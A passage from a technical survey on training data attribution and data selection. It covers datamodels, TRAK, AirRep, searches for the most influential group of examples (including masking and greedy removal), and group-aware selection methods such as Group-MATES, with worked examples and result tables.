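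A linear datamodel can't represent interactions because, as *DsDm* (2024) points out, it gives each example a fixed effect, whatever other examples are in the set. But it estimates that effect differently from an influence function. Each coefficient is roughly the example's average effect over many random subsets, including some that lack similar examples.

The two duplicate points from earlier show the difference. Adding one copy raises the slope by 0.909 if the other is absent and by 0.043 if it is present. With random halves of a large dataset, each case occurs about half the time, so each copy's coefficient is about 0.476. The two coefficients add up to the correct effect for the pair, but each is far too large for either copy alone.

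The coefficients also depend on subset size. If each subset keeps three quarters of the data, the other copy is usually present, so each coefficient falls to 0.26 and the estimate for the pair is only 0.52. Ilyas and colleagues also found that datamodels fitted with different subset sizes were good at predicting different kinds of removal. If there are ten copies and each subset keeps a random half of the data, the coefficients add up to about 0.074, while removing all ten copies changes the slope by 0.990. This estimate is 13 times too small, compared with 101 times for influence functions.

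A datamodel can be nonlinear. Heidari and colleagues' interaction models, described earlier, fit the same kind of data but add terms for examples that act together. Separating the effects of these terms requires enough training runs, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of examples.

### Approximating datamodels with gradients

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, get similar scores from far fewer trained models. They approximate the network with a logistic regression and use a formula for the effect of deleting one example:

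1. Take the log-odds of the correct answer as the model's output and approximate it as linear in the parameters. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose features are its gradients.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector $\phi_i$. This approximately preserves dot products.
3. Score each training example with a simplified Newton step, $\phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$. Here $\phi$ is the query's vector, the rows of $\Phi$ are the training vectors, and $p_i$ is the model's probability for the correct answer on example $i$.
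4. Repeat this for several models trained on random subsets and average the results.
5. Shrink all scores toward zero and set the smallest ones to zero.

The full Newton formula also divides by one minus the example's leverage, which is the correction used in rescaled influence functions. Park and colleagues leave out this division because it made little difference in their experiments. Training on random subsets in the fourth step is meant to help with duplicate examples, since some of the models will have seen only one copy and have a larger gradient for it.

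On CIFAR-10 and a question-answering task, TRAK predicted the results of retraining on random subsets about as well as datamodels did, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster to compute. Both methods assume that a subset's result can be predicted by adding up its members' scores, as Park and colleagues state explicitly. Random subsets rarely reveal where this assumption fails, so the agreement between TRAK and datamodels does not show that either can predict the effect of removing a cluster of near-copies.

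### Learning to score a whole set

AirRep, from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, changes how a set's score depends on its members. It uses a small text encoder, a network that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers. The dot product $s_i$ of the query's list with training example $i$'s list measures their similarity. AirRep then takes a weighted average over the set:

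$$f(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i s_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{|s_i|}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{|s_j|}}$$

Sun and colleagues call this attention-based pooling. Examples with a strong positive or negative similarity count more, and each example's weight depends on the other examples in the set. Suppose a set has four examples, each with a similarity of 0. Replacing one with an example whose similarity is 2 raises the score from 0 to 1.42. Replacing a second one in the same way adds only 0.34, which brings the score to 1.76.

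They trained the encoder on comparisons between actual training runs:

1. Take 100,000 training texts and 10,000 separate texts to serve as queries.
2. Draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 training texts and fine-tune a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on each.
3. Measure every fine-tuned model's loss on every query, and standardize the losses for each query so that hard and easy queries count alike.
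4. For each query and each pair of subsets, train the encoder to give a higher score to the subset that led to the lower loss. Pairs with nearly equal losses do not count, because random variation between runs could have decided their order.

Repeating the first three steps 100 times gave 10,000 fine-tuned models. The encoder learns from comparisons to rank sets rather than predict the size of their effects. By contrast, *Neural Networks for Learnable and Scalable Influence Estimation of Instruction Fine-Tuning Data* (2025) trains small networks to estimate existing influence scores. This takes up to 99% less computation, but a network that imitates additive scores has the same limits as those scores.

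Sun and colleagues tested AirRep with the linear datamodeling score on data that it had not seen in training. They compared it with LoGra, an influence-function method that uses compressed gradients:

| Method | Numbers stored per text | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AirRep | 384 | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 | 0.262 |
| LoGra, large | 18,432 | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 | 0.185 |
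| LoGra, small | 1,152 | 0.133 | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.248 | 0.138 |
| AirRep's encoder before training | 384 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 | 0.077 |

AirRep was clearly better than the large version of LoGra on Alpaca and SafeRLHF and only slightly better on the other two datasets. The same encoder, trained on results from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, also did about as well as the best gradient methods for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

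Most of the improvement came from training the encoder. The trained encoder scored 0.198 with a plain average and 0.262 with attention. Adding attention to the untrained encoder or to LoGra helped only slightly.

The gain from attention also doesn't show that AirRep has learned which examples interact. Sun and colleagues observe that each query depends on only a few training examples, and attention reduces the noise from the others. The weights depend on each example's similarity to the query, not on the similarity between training examples. In the example above, the score would be the same whether the second text with a similarity of 2 was a copy of the first or had entirely different content. A weighted average also can't exceed the largest value in it, so AirRep can't represent two examples that are useless alone but valuable together.

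Once trained, AirRep is about 80 times faster than LoGra and needs about 50 times less storage. Sun and colleagues estimate that, with training included, AirRep breaks even at about 475,000 texts, where both methods take 5.6 GPU-hours. With 24 GPU-hours, AirRep could process over 100 million texts and LoGra about 2 million. This estimate uses a version of AirRep with much less training, which only matches the accuracy of the small version of LoGra. Reaching the accuracy in the table takes more training, so that version would break even later unless someone reuses an already trained encoder.

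## Can the most influential group be found?

The previous sections started from a known group, such as one crowdworker's examples, and estimated the effect of removing it. A harder task is to search the training set for the group of at most $k$ examples whose removal changes the target most. Hu and colleagues call this *most influential subset selection*:

$$S^*=\arg\max_{|S|\le k}\,\big[f(\hat\theta_{-S})-f(\hat\theta)\big]$$

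The search depends on accurate estimates for extreme groups, and those are often the groups that the plain sum gets wrong.

### Too many groups to try

Retraining once for each possible group, with that group left out, is certain to find $S^*$, but the number of groups is enormous. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) gives the example of dropping 4 observations out of 400. There are about a billion ways to do this, so at one second per analysis, trying them all would take 33 years. For 16 observations out of 16,500, *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) puts the time at more than $10^{46}$ years.

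Better algorithms can speed up the search only to a point. Huang and colleagues cite a proof by Moitra and Rohatgi that, for linear regression, the time needed to decide whether dropping $k$ observations can bring a coefficient to zero must grow like the number of observations raised to a power proportional to the number of features.

If a group's estimated effect is the sum of its members' scores, finding the most influential group of size $k$ only requires sorting the scores and taking the $k$ highest. (If fewer than $k$ scores have the desired sign, a smaller group has a larger estimated effect.) This method, top-$k$ selection, finds the group whose removal has the largest estimated effect, which may not be the group with the largest actual effect.

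### Would dropping a little data overturn a conclusion?

Broderick and colleagues use this sorting method to check studies in economics. A study's sample always differs somewhat from the population to which a policy will apply, and some intended participants refuse to answer or cannot be found. If dropping 0.1% of the sample reverses the result, it may not hold for a slightly different population.

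The check has three steps:

1. Compute each observation's influence on the quantity behind the conclusion, such as a regression coefficient.
2. Sort the observations and add up the largest scores in the direction that would undermine the conclusion, up to a chosen share of the data (often 1%).
3. If the predicted change is large enough, rerun the analysis without those observations.

The conclusion may be the sign of an effect or its statistical significance. For significance, the target is the end of the confidence interval nearer to zero. Broderick and colleagues call the predicted change the *approximate maximum influence perturbation* (AMIP).

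Broderick and colleagues studied a randomized trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect of access to credit on household profit was $-4.55$ dollars every two weeks (adjusted for purchasing power), with a standard error of 5.88. One household had an influence score of 4.95, so dropping it should raise the estimate to 0.40. When they reran the regression without that household, the estimate was 0.4 with a standard error of 3.19. Dropping 15 households gave an estimate of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant increase in profit.

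The sign change is not very surprising, because the original estimate was well within one standard error of zero. The significant gain after dropping fewer than 0.1% of the households is more troubling. The standard error fell so much because the squared influence scores add up to the squared robust standard error, and the first household alone contributed $4.95^2/5.88^2$, about 70% of that sum.

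Dropping a small fraction of the data can overturn a result even when the sample is large. Suppose the influence scores follow a normal distribution, and let $\sigma$ be the standard error multiplied by the square root of the sample size $n$. Dropping the most influential 1% of the data then moves the estimate by about $0.027\sigma$, however large $n$ is. The 95% confidence interval extends $1.96\sigma/\sqrt n$ to either side of the estimate, which is less than $0.027\sigma$ once $n$ exceeds about 5,400. In a study of a million people, dropping the most influential 1% can eliminate a small but highly significant effect, even if the model is correct and the data contain no unusual observations.

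Broderick and colleagues therefore advise more care in applying a result to other populations if it fails the check, but they do not advise discarding it. Some of the results they examined survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

The microcredit regression is an easy case for influence functions. Its only explanatory variable is whether a household was offered credit, so each household's leverage is one divided by the number of households in its arm of the trial. This leverage is tiny, and the predicted change was almost exact. Datasets with high-leverage points are much harder cases.

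### Two outliers that hide each other

Huang and colleagues prove that sorting can fail with only two outliers and one feature. In a small version of their construction, the model is $y=\theta x$, and the data are five points at $(1,-1)$, five at $(-1,1)$ and two outliers at $(10,10)$ and $(10,14)$. The slope is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the $x^2$, which is $230/210=1.095$. The ten ordinary points alone would give a slope of $-1$.

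Suppose an analyst wants to know whether dropping two points can make the slope negative:

| Dropped | Slope predicted by influence | Actual slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one ordinary point | 1.105 | 1.105 |
| (10, 10) | 1.141 | 1.182 |
| (10, 14) | 0.950 | 0.818 |
| both outliers | 0.995 | −1 |

Only $(10,14)$ has a score in the right direction, so the sort selects only that point. The analyst concludes that the slope stays positive, although dropping both outliers makes it $-1$.

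This happens because $(10,14)$ pulls the fitted line up to 10.95 at $x=10$, above the other outlier, $(10,10)$. That second point therefore seems to hold the slope down, and dropping it alone does raise the slope. Statisticians call this *masking*, in which one outlier hides the effect of another.

Better single scores would not help, because sorting by the exact leave-one-out effects, $-0.277$ and $+0.087$, gives the same selection. These two effects sum to $-0.190$, while the actual change is $-2.095$. If we move the outliers to $(100,100)$ and $(100,104)$, the sum shrinks to $-0.002$ but the actual change stays close to $-2$. Huang and colleagues prove that the sum tends to zero as such a pair moves further away.

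### How often does sorting fail?

Huang and colleagues looked for failures in data that could arise without anyone trying to fool the method. In every case, dropping at most 1% of the observations was enough to change the sign of a coefficient. They compared sorting with a greedy method, described below, that refits the regression after each removal:

| Data | Enough to drop | Original coefficient | Predicted after sorting by influence | Actual after dropping the sorted group | After greedy removal |
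| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 simulated points and one extreme outlier | 1 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 | −1.000 |
| 1,000 simulated points and a distant group of ten | 10 | about 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.279 | −0.990 |
| Activity of two genes in 65,539 mouse cells | 172 | 0.536 | 0.451 | 0.355 | −0.003 |
| Pool area and price of 340 houses | 3 | 207.8 | 67.9 | 39.8 | −6.7 |
| Body measurements of about 130 sparrows | 1 | −0.69 | −0.401 | 0.399 | 0.399 |

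The failure in the first row is due entirely to leverage. The outlier lies at $x=y=10^6$, so far from the other points that the fitted line passes almost exactly through it. Its residual and influence score are therefore close to zero, and sorting by influence score drops an ordinary point instead. Sorting by exact leave-one-out effects solves this case because those effects include the correction for leverage.

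That correction does not fix the failure in the second row, where the problem is masking. The ten distant points follow the same downward trend as the other 1,000, but they sit higher and far to the right, so a line through all the data slopes upwards. Both kinds of sorting dropped eight of the distant points and two ordinary ones. The remaining two distant points kept the slope positive.

Huang and colleagues had to thin the house and sparrow data so that a few observations made up about 1% of the total. They also report two ecological datasets on which every method found the right points. So although the failures are realistic, their number does not show how common they are in practice. In all their examples of masking, the points to drop had extremely high leverage, and a simple scatter plot would have shown them.

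Hu and colleagues reach similar conclusions about the exact problem of finding $S^*$. In linear regression, sorting by exact leave-one-out effects always works when all cross-leverages are zero, but they prove that one nonzero cross-leverage can make it fail. A cluster of similar examples can have the largest joint effect even when the examples in another cluster have larger individual effects. The effects of the two top-ranked examples can also partly cancel, as in their regression described earlier.

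They also question whether the linear datamodeling score is a good way to judge attribution methods. A method may score highly because it attributes behaviour well, or only because it fits the score's assumption that the effects of training examples add up.

### Removing one example at a time

The usual remedy is *adaptive greedy removal*, which Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed for this purpose in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2021):

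1. Fit the model and score every remaining example.
2. Remove the example with the largest score in the desired direction.
3. Refit the model without it, recompute all the scores, and repeat until $k$ examples are gone or no score has the desired sign.

(Greedy *addition* of training data, as in the algorithm of Heo and colleagues, also picks one example at a time but updates the scores without refitting.)

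In the example with two outliers, the first round removes $(10,14)$ and the slope falls to 0.818. The new line passes below $(10,10)$, so removing that point now lowers the slope. The estimated effect of removing any ordinary point is still an increase in slope. The second round therefore removes $(10,10)$, and the slope becomes $-1$.

Hu and colleagues also tested the method on problems other than masking. In one simulation, 100 of 1,000 training points shared the same features, far from the rest. They formed two clusters of 50, one with labels that were too high and one with labels that were too low. Sorting and greedy removal performed similarly until they had removed about 50 points, the equivalent of one cluster. After that, greedy removal did clearly better because its scores accounted for the removed cluster.

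It also found groups with larger average effects in a linear regression on concrete strength, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms and a small neural network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits. It did so at every group size tested, up to 50 examples for the network.

#### When greedy removal fails

A greedy search cannot undo an early choice. In the earlier model with two slopes, where the target is their sum, removing one of the two duplicate points lowers the target by 0.043, but removing both lowers it by 0.952. If another example affects only the second slope and lowers the target by 0.1, greedy removal with $k=2$ takes that example first and then one duplicate. This lowers the target by 0.143 in total, much less than the 0.952 from removing the best pair, the two duplicates.

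If we allow a third removal, the greedy search removes the other duplicate and the total fall is 1.052. But with twenty unrelated examples that each had an effect of about 0.1, it would remove all twenty before either duplicate.

Hu and colleagues prove that greedy removal fails in this way when clusters of copies compete. They also prove that, for pairs whose effects partly cancel, greedy removal finds the best pair in their regression setting as long as that pair includes the example with the largest single effect.

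A general guarantee of finding the most influential group is unlikely. A greedy method reaches at least 63% of the best possible value if the returns from each further removal diminish, but when there are duplicate examples, the returns grow. Hu and colleagues show that returns rarely diminish throughout for a second-order estimate of the effect in linear regression. If the residuals are random and symmetric, the probability that returns diminish throughout is below 0.1% for as few as 20 examples.

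Huang and colleagues are more optimistic because they ask an easier question, which is whether a method can find a small group that reverses a result, even if it isn't the smallest. If dropping three observations out of 10,000 reverses a result, an analyst does not much care that two would have been enough. By this standard, greedy removal with exact leave-one-out effects passed all of their tests, and they found failures only in data built to defeat it. The version that uses influence scores failed on the single extreme outlier, because refitting cannot help when only one removal is allowed and the first pick is wrong.

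#### What it costs

Refitting a linear regression takes little compute. On simulated data with 75,000 observations and 50 features, Huang and colleagues found that sorting took less than a tenth of a second and greedy removal with exact effects took 76 seconds. NetApprox, a method by Moitra and Rohatgi that solves many linear programs, took almost an hour. It also missed the sparrow that the greedy method found.

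For neural networks, computation time is a serious obstacle. Calculating exact leave-one-out effects would require retraining once per example in every round, so Hu and colleagues used influence scores averaged over five networks instead. They also removed five examples per round and started each retraining from the previous parameters, which shortened it from 30 epochs to 8. Finding up to 50 influential images for each of 50 test images still took about 28 hours.

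The number of rounds grows with the size of the group. Removing 10,000 examples from a language model's training data would take 10,000 training runs one at a time, or 100 runs in batches of 100, though examples within a batch could still mask one another's influence.

### Optimizing a second-order estimate

Basu and colleagues tried to search for the whole group at once. Their second-order estimate of a group's effect, described earlier, contains a term for each example and a term for each pair. Let $w_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is in the group and 0 if not. The search then becomes

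$$\max_w\; c_1\,w^\top a+c_2\,w^\top B\,w\qquad\text{with at most }k\text{ nonzero entries in }w$$

Here $a$ holds the single scores, $B$ holds the pair terms, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that depend on the group's share of the data. Without $B$, we could again find the most influential group by sorting the examples by their single scores.

The limit on the number of nonzero entries makes the problem combinatorial. Basu and colleagues therefore replace it with a limit on the sum of the absolute weights, which allows fractional values. They improve the weights by gradient steps, moving them back into the allowed region after each step. Because the pair terms can make the objective curve up or down, these steps may end at a solution that is only locally best.

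One test of the search used logistic regression on 20,000 synthetic points with five features, in four round clusters. For groups of 10% to 30% of the data, the search found groups with higher estimated influence than those picked by top-k selection or the average of 100 random groups. The gap was widest for large groups.

However, they evaluated the selected groups with the same second-order estimate that the search had maximized, and they did not retrain the model without those groups. The result shows that the optimizer works, but not that removing the groups it selects has a larger actual effect. An optimizer tends to select groups whose effects the estimate exaggerates. The search could also miss duplicates, because the second-order estimate is still far too small for them.

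### What a search can prove

Retraining without a group, however it was chosen, gives a lower bound on the largest effect of removing any group of that size, because the most influential group has at least as large an effect as any other. Broderick and colleagues point out that this bound takes only one additional analysis. The bound holds even if the estimate is poor, because the estimate is used only to choose the group.

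The extra run is worthwhile because influence scores can predict the wrong sign. In the sparrow data, they predicted that the coefficient would stay negative, at $-0.401$, after the selected bird was removed, but rerunning the regression without that bird gave $+0.399$.

Failing to find a group proves much less than finding one. In the house data, dropping the three houses that the sort selected left the coefficient at 39.8, so an analyst might have called the result robust. Dropping a different three would have made it negative. Proving robustness requires a lower bound on the size of any group whose removal would overturn the result. Huang and colleagues mention algorithms that compute such bounds for linear regression, though these do not identify the group.

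With neural networks, even the lower bound is only a statistical estimate, because results vary between training runs. If researchers test many candidate groups by retraining without each one, and keep the group with the largest measured effect, part of that effect is probably luck, so they should measure it again with new runs.

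## Does selecting by group influence beat random and single-point selection?

In the two studies that test the group term directly, models trained on data selected with it did better on average than models trained on a random selection or on the examples with the best single scores. The gain varies a lot between tasks, and part of it may come from variety in the selected data, which rules that need less compute can also provide. Selecting the top k examples by single score often did worse than selecting at random.

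### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers should compare a selection method with random selection using the same number of examples or the same amount of text. They should also use the same training recipe for both selections, because an extra pass through the data or a different learning rate can change the result by itself.

A single random selection is an unreliable baseline because scores can vary widely between runs. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, ran random selection three times, each time from a newly sampled pool. The resulting models solved 52.9%, 28.2% and 35.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. A method that scored 40% would have beaten two of these models and lost to the other by 12.9 percentage points.

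When Su and colleagues retrained models on identical selections with different random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of about 4.25 points. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so a five-point lead from one run per method is weak evidence that one method is better.

To learn whether modeling interactions helps, researchers also need to test their method with only the group term removed. Selection methods differ in many other ways, such as how they compress gradients and whether they use the inverse Hessian. If a group-aware method beats LESS, which ranks examples by cosine similarity, any of these differences could be the reason. Nayak and colleagues note that many studies also don't report the model's score before fine-tuning, which is needed to tell whether the selected data helped at all.

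### The same method with and without interactions

Heo and colleagues first ran this comparison on small image classifiers. They selected between 500 and 5,000 images from a pool of 5,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing, then trained a new network on only the selected images. They repeated each test with five seeds.

The greedy algorithm, which lowers a candidate's score if it overlaps with earlier picks, gave the lowest test loss on both datasets. Selecting the top k examples by their individual scores did worse than random selection. Adding Basu and colleagues' correction to the parameter shift improved on the plain scores but still did worse than random selection for most budgets.

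Top-k selection failed largely because of the mix of classes it chose. At small budgets, it picked images from only a few of the ten classes, and a network cannot learn to recognize a class missing from its training data. An example's individual score does not fall as similar examples are selected, so if the model is weakest on shirts, the thousandth shirt can still score highly.

Interaction-aware selection kept the classes about as balanced as random selection did but produced a better network, so class balance cannot explain its lead over random selection. Class balance could still explain much of its lead over top-k selection. Taking the top-scoring examples within each class would also have prevented the collapse, but Heo and colleagues did not test that rule.

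Their larger experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. For each of seven tasks, they selected 5% of the pool and fine-tuned the model on those examples. The additive baseline used the same gradients and curvature estimates as the interaction-aware method but simply took the highest single scores. Two other baselines, RDS+ and NV-Embed, chose the examples whose text representations were most similar to those of the target task. These are the mean scores over five seeds:

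| Task | Random | Additive influence | LESS | RDS+ | NV-Embed | Interaction-aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.75 | 19.35 | 41.83 | 58.44 | 57.97 | 52.69 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.65 | 20.63 | 8.82 | 24.65 | 8.43 | 30.94 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.03 | 88.72 | 90.11 | 88.70 | 89.01 | 90.44 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.46 | 48.66 | 62.11 | 52.19 | 53.94 | 63.43 |
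| PIQA (physical common sense) | 77.50 | 77.38 | 77.40 | 75.14 | 75.13 | 79.39 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.85 | 69.52 | 71.19 | 70.88 | 71.75 | 71.17 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 75.76 | 76.92 | 76.73 | 57.60 | 76.52 | 79.87 |
| Average | 63.00 | 57.31 | 61.17 | 61.09 | 61.82 | 66.85 |

The interaction-aware method beat both random selection and the additive baseline on all seven tasks. It led the additive baseline by 9.5 points on average, but half of that lead came from GSM8K, where the additive baseline did very badly. On the other six tasks, it led the additive baseline by an average of 5.6 points and random selection by 3.5.

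Whether LESS looks better or worse than random selection also depends on one task, AQuA. Without it, LESS averaged 69.9 and random selection 69.4. LESS scored 8.82% on AQuA, where guessing would give about 20% because each question has five answer options. A score that far below guessing suggests that the selected data systematically pushed the model towards wrong options.

The additive baseline omits both the self terms and the pair terms. The pair terms probably account for most of the improvement, because once thousands of examples have been selected, a candidate has thousands of pair terms and only one self term.

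Both text-similarity baselines beat the interaction-aware method on GSM8K by more than five points. Heo and colleagues suggest that GSM8K suits these baselines because its problems are so alike, with elementary arithmetic, short descriptions and a single whole number as the answer. A search for similar texts can therefore find near-copies of the test problems. If that is right, penalizing overlap hurts performance on narrow tasks.

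Including the warm-up training, the additive and interaction-aware methods each took about 31 GPU-hours for this pool, while LESS took 315.

### Learning interactions from measured effects

Heo and colleagues' interactions come from a formula. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, measure the effects of pairs of texts and train a small model to predict them. Their method, Group-MATES, selects data for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of general text. It has four steps:

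1. Take the current version of the language model and 80,000 pairs of texts. For each pair, train a copy of the model on the first text and then the second, and record how much the loss falls on 128 reference examples.
2. Train a small text encoder to predict these measured changes.
3. Use the encoder to search 800,000 texts for ones with unusually high or low predicted influence, and pair them with texts that are unusually similar or dissimilar to them. Measure these pairs as well and train the encoder again.
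4. Divide the pool into 10,000 clusters, then select texts one at a time within each cluster, taking account of those already chosen.

The third step matters because two random web texts are rarely closely related, so a random sample contains few strong interactions. One round of this step raised the best rank correlation between predicted and measured pair effects by 0.2, and a second round added little.

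The encoder gives each text a predicted individual influence, $a_1$ or $a_2$, and compares the two texts by a similarity $s$ between $-1$ and 1. The predicted influence of the pair is

$$a_1+\alpha\Big(1-\frac s\beta\Big)a_2$$

where training adjusts the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which both start at 1. Suppose the individual influences are 1.0 and 0.8. With the starting constants, the pair's influence is 1.08 if the similarity is 0.9, and 1.8 (the plain sum) if the similarity is 0. If the similarity is $-0.5$, the pair is complementary and its influence is 2.2.

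If two texts are useless alone but valuable together, the formula still predicts zero influence for the pair, because both individual influences are zero. The trained encoder identified redundant pairs well but missed many of the strongest complementary ones. It did find some, including a worked equation that uses a greatest common divisor, paired with a text that defines the term.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on DCLM, a benchmark that fixes the training recipe and evaluation tasks so that only the choice of data differs. Its pool is already filtered and free of most duplicates, which makes random selection hard to beat. MATES, the predecessor of Group-MATES, scores texts individually. Quad estimates influence for whole clusters and also encourages variety. The scores below are averages over 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1:

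| Selection | 412M-parameter model | 1.4B-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.214 | 0.295 |
| Classifier for educational value | 0.218 | 0.293 |
| Quad | 0.224 | 0.293 |
| MATES | 0.223 | 0.303 |
| Group-MATES without the relationship weights | 0.227 | not reported |
| Group-MATES | 0.235 | 0.307 |

Group-MATES improved on random selection by a relative 10.1% for the smaller model and 4.2% for the larger one, or 0.022 and 0.012 on the benchmark's scale. In the final version of the study, *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) report gains of 3.5% to 9.4% over random selection for three model sizes, the largest with 3 billion parameters. They describe this as nearly double the improvement from the best methods that select examples individually.

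Removing the relationship weights lowered the smaller model's gain over random selection from 0.022 to 0.014, so roughly a third of the gain depends on the interactions these weights capture. The five symbolic problem-solving tasks account for nearly nine tenths of that drop, with their average score falling from 0.205 to 0.175. Scores on the other 17 tasks changed little. None of these results have error bars, so it is unclear how similar they would be in a second training run.

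The comparison keeps the amount of training text equal, but not the total computation. Selection took 12% of all computation for the smaller model and 7% for the larger one. With the same total computation, random selection could have trained the smaller model for about 14% longer. That probably wouldn't close the gap, since the paper's final version reports that Group-MATES needs up to 1.75 times fewer tokens to reach the same performance.

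Better predictions of the interactions could improve selection further. In a test over the last 100 steps of training, Yu and colleagues also chose data greedily by measuring group influence directly, which is far too slow for ordinary use. This gave nearly twice the benefit of individual selection. Selection with their encoder fell between the two, with scores about 6% higher than individual selection.

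### Is variety enough?

A group-aware method usually selects more varied data than top-k selection, so perhaps any varied selection would do as well and the influence scores add nothing. Comparing against random selection, which is also varied, is one way to test this. A better test keeps the mix of data fixed and changes only whether influence decides which examples to take.

Su and colleagues used a design close to this one. Their pool had 5,000 training problems from GSM8K and 5,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of general instructions. They scored all 10,000 by gradient similarity to a set of GSM8K problems, selected 1,000, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on those.

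Top-k selection took 1,000 GSM8K problems and no Dolly examples in all three runs, and most of the prompts it chose were between 30 and 66 words long. The alternative used the same scores with quotas. It took 500 examples from each source, divided equally among four groups by prompt length, and chose the highest-scoring examples within each group. These are the shares of GSM8K test problems that the models solved:

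| Selection | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.529 | 0.282 | 0.355 | 0.389 |
| Random, with prompt lengths like those of top-k | 0.356 | 0.434 | 0.180 | 0.323 |
| Top-k influence | 0.196 | 0.237 | 0.356 | 0.263 |
| Influence with quotas | 0.661 | 0.453 | 0.544 | 0.553 |

Adding quotas to the same scores more than doubled the average accuracy. On a second mathematics test, ASDiv, it rose from 0.163 to 0.339, compared with 0.248 for random selection.

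Variety alone cannot explain the result, because random selection had almost the same mix of data as selection with quotas. The length groups within each source were equal in size, so a random 1,000 examples contain on average 125 from each of the eight groups, which is the quota. The two selections differed mainly in which examples they took from each group, and choosing them by influence instead of at random raised accuracy by at least 13 points in every run.

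In this experiment, influence scores were useful only when combined with a rule that kept the data varied. Without such a rule, top-k selection was 12.6 points worse than random selection on average. The size of this harm is less certain, because the average comes mostly from the first run, where the gap was 33 points. In the third run, the two methods were equal.

These scores are lower than Qwen3-4B-Base normally gets on GSM8K when it sees a few solved examples first. The fine-tuned models were trained on examples in a chat format and had to produce an exactly matching answer within 256 tokens, so some of the differences in score may reflect whether a model finished its answer in the expected form rather than how well it could do the mathematics.

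#### How much depends on the quotas

The choice of quotas strongly affected accuracy. On 200 test problems in the first run, quotas for length alone gave 10%, quotas for source alone gave 41%, and both together gave 65.5%. Raising the share of GSM8K problems from 50% to 70% lowered accuracy to 40%, even though GSM8K was the target.

Su and colleagues also replaced the source labels with clusters of similar gradients. With quotas proportional to cluster size, the model solved 57.9% of the full test, compared with 52.9% for random selection in that run. With equal quotas for every cluster, it solved only 35.0%. The five-point lead over random selection is within the noise of a single run, so this does not show that the method works without labels.

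The benefit of selecting by influence may also be specific to the model that supplied the gradients. Mistral-7B solved 39.7% of the problems when trained on the examples chosen for Qwen in the first run, compared with 42.7% when trained on random data. The 3-point deficit could be chance, but Mistral did not show the 13-point advantage that Qwen had gained from these examples.

Quotas force the selection to cover several kinds of data, but they are not a form of group influence, because two near-copies in the same group still each get full credit for the same information. The experiment shows that influence and variety work well together. It does not test whether estimating interactions works better than setting quotas, and no study described here compares the two on the same scores.

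#### Reusing old gradients

Su and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce the computation needed for repeated selection. An example's gradient changes as the model learns, so a method that selects data at several points in training normally has to recompute every gradient each time. They stored the gradients from step 80 of a short warm-up run and combined them with fresh query gradients at step 120.

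The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.952 to 0.991 with fully recomputed scores, but they missed 10% to 22% of the examples in the true top 1,000. Earlier in training, between steps 40 and 80, one model's rank correlation was 0.91, but only 63% of the top 1,000 were the same. The selected set can therefore change a lot even when the correlation over the whole pool is high.

Recomputing gradients only for the 30% of examples with the highest old scores fixed this. Suppose the new cutoff is 10 and no score has changed by more than 1. An example with an old score below 9 cannot have reached the cutoff, so its gradient does not need updating. In all seven settings, the partial recomputation recovered the same top 1,000 examples as a full one. With quotas, the same reasoning applies within each group, and recomputing the top 30% of every group recovered 92% to 100% of the selection.

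The fine-tuning tests used the simpler version, which recomputes gradients for the top 30% of the whole pool. It reached 51.0% on GSM8K, compared with 55.3% when all gradients were recomputed, and each selection took 3.4 times less computation. The saving begins with the second selection, because the first still requires computing every gradient.

### Separating the scores from the selection rule

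A selection method compares training examples with queries, then applies a rule to choose a set based on those comparisons. Nayak and colleagues varied the comparison and the rule separately. For the comparison, they tested gradient similarity (as in LESS), similarity between the model's internal representations (RDS+) and similarity from a separate text-embedding model.

For each measure, they sorted the candidates into ten bands by distance from the queries, then trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. With gradients, the loss on the queries rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. The other two measures showed little or no such pattern, and for some tasks their farthest band gave the lowest loss.

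A lower loss did not always mean a better model. In the nearest band, the text-embedding model's selection did better than the gradient selection on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss on the queries. Influence functions usually estimate a loss, so a developer who cares about accuracy could select the wrong data even with a perfect estimate of group influence.

The next test used budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples, with three seeds and three separate random selections. All measures used the round-robin rule. Gradients gave the best results on three of the five tasks, and RDS+ gave the best results on GSM8K. Random selection was competitive on a programming task at larger budgets. More generally, random selection tended to lose at small budgets and often matched or beat popular methods at large ones. A large random sample may already contain most of the useful kinds of data, which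 would explain this pattern.

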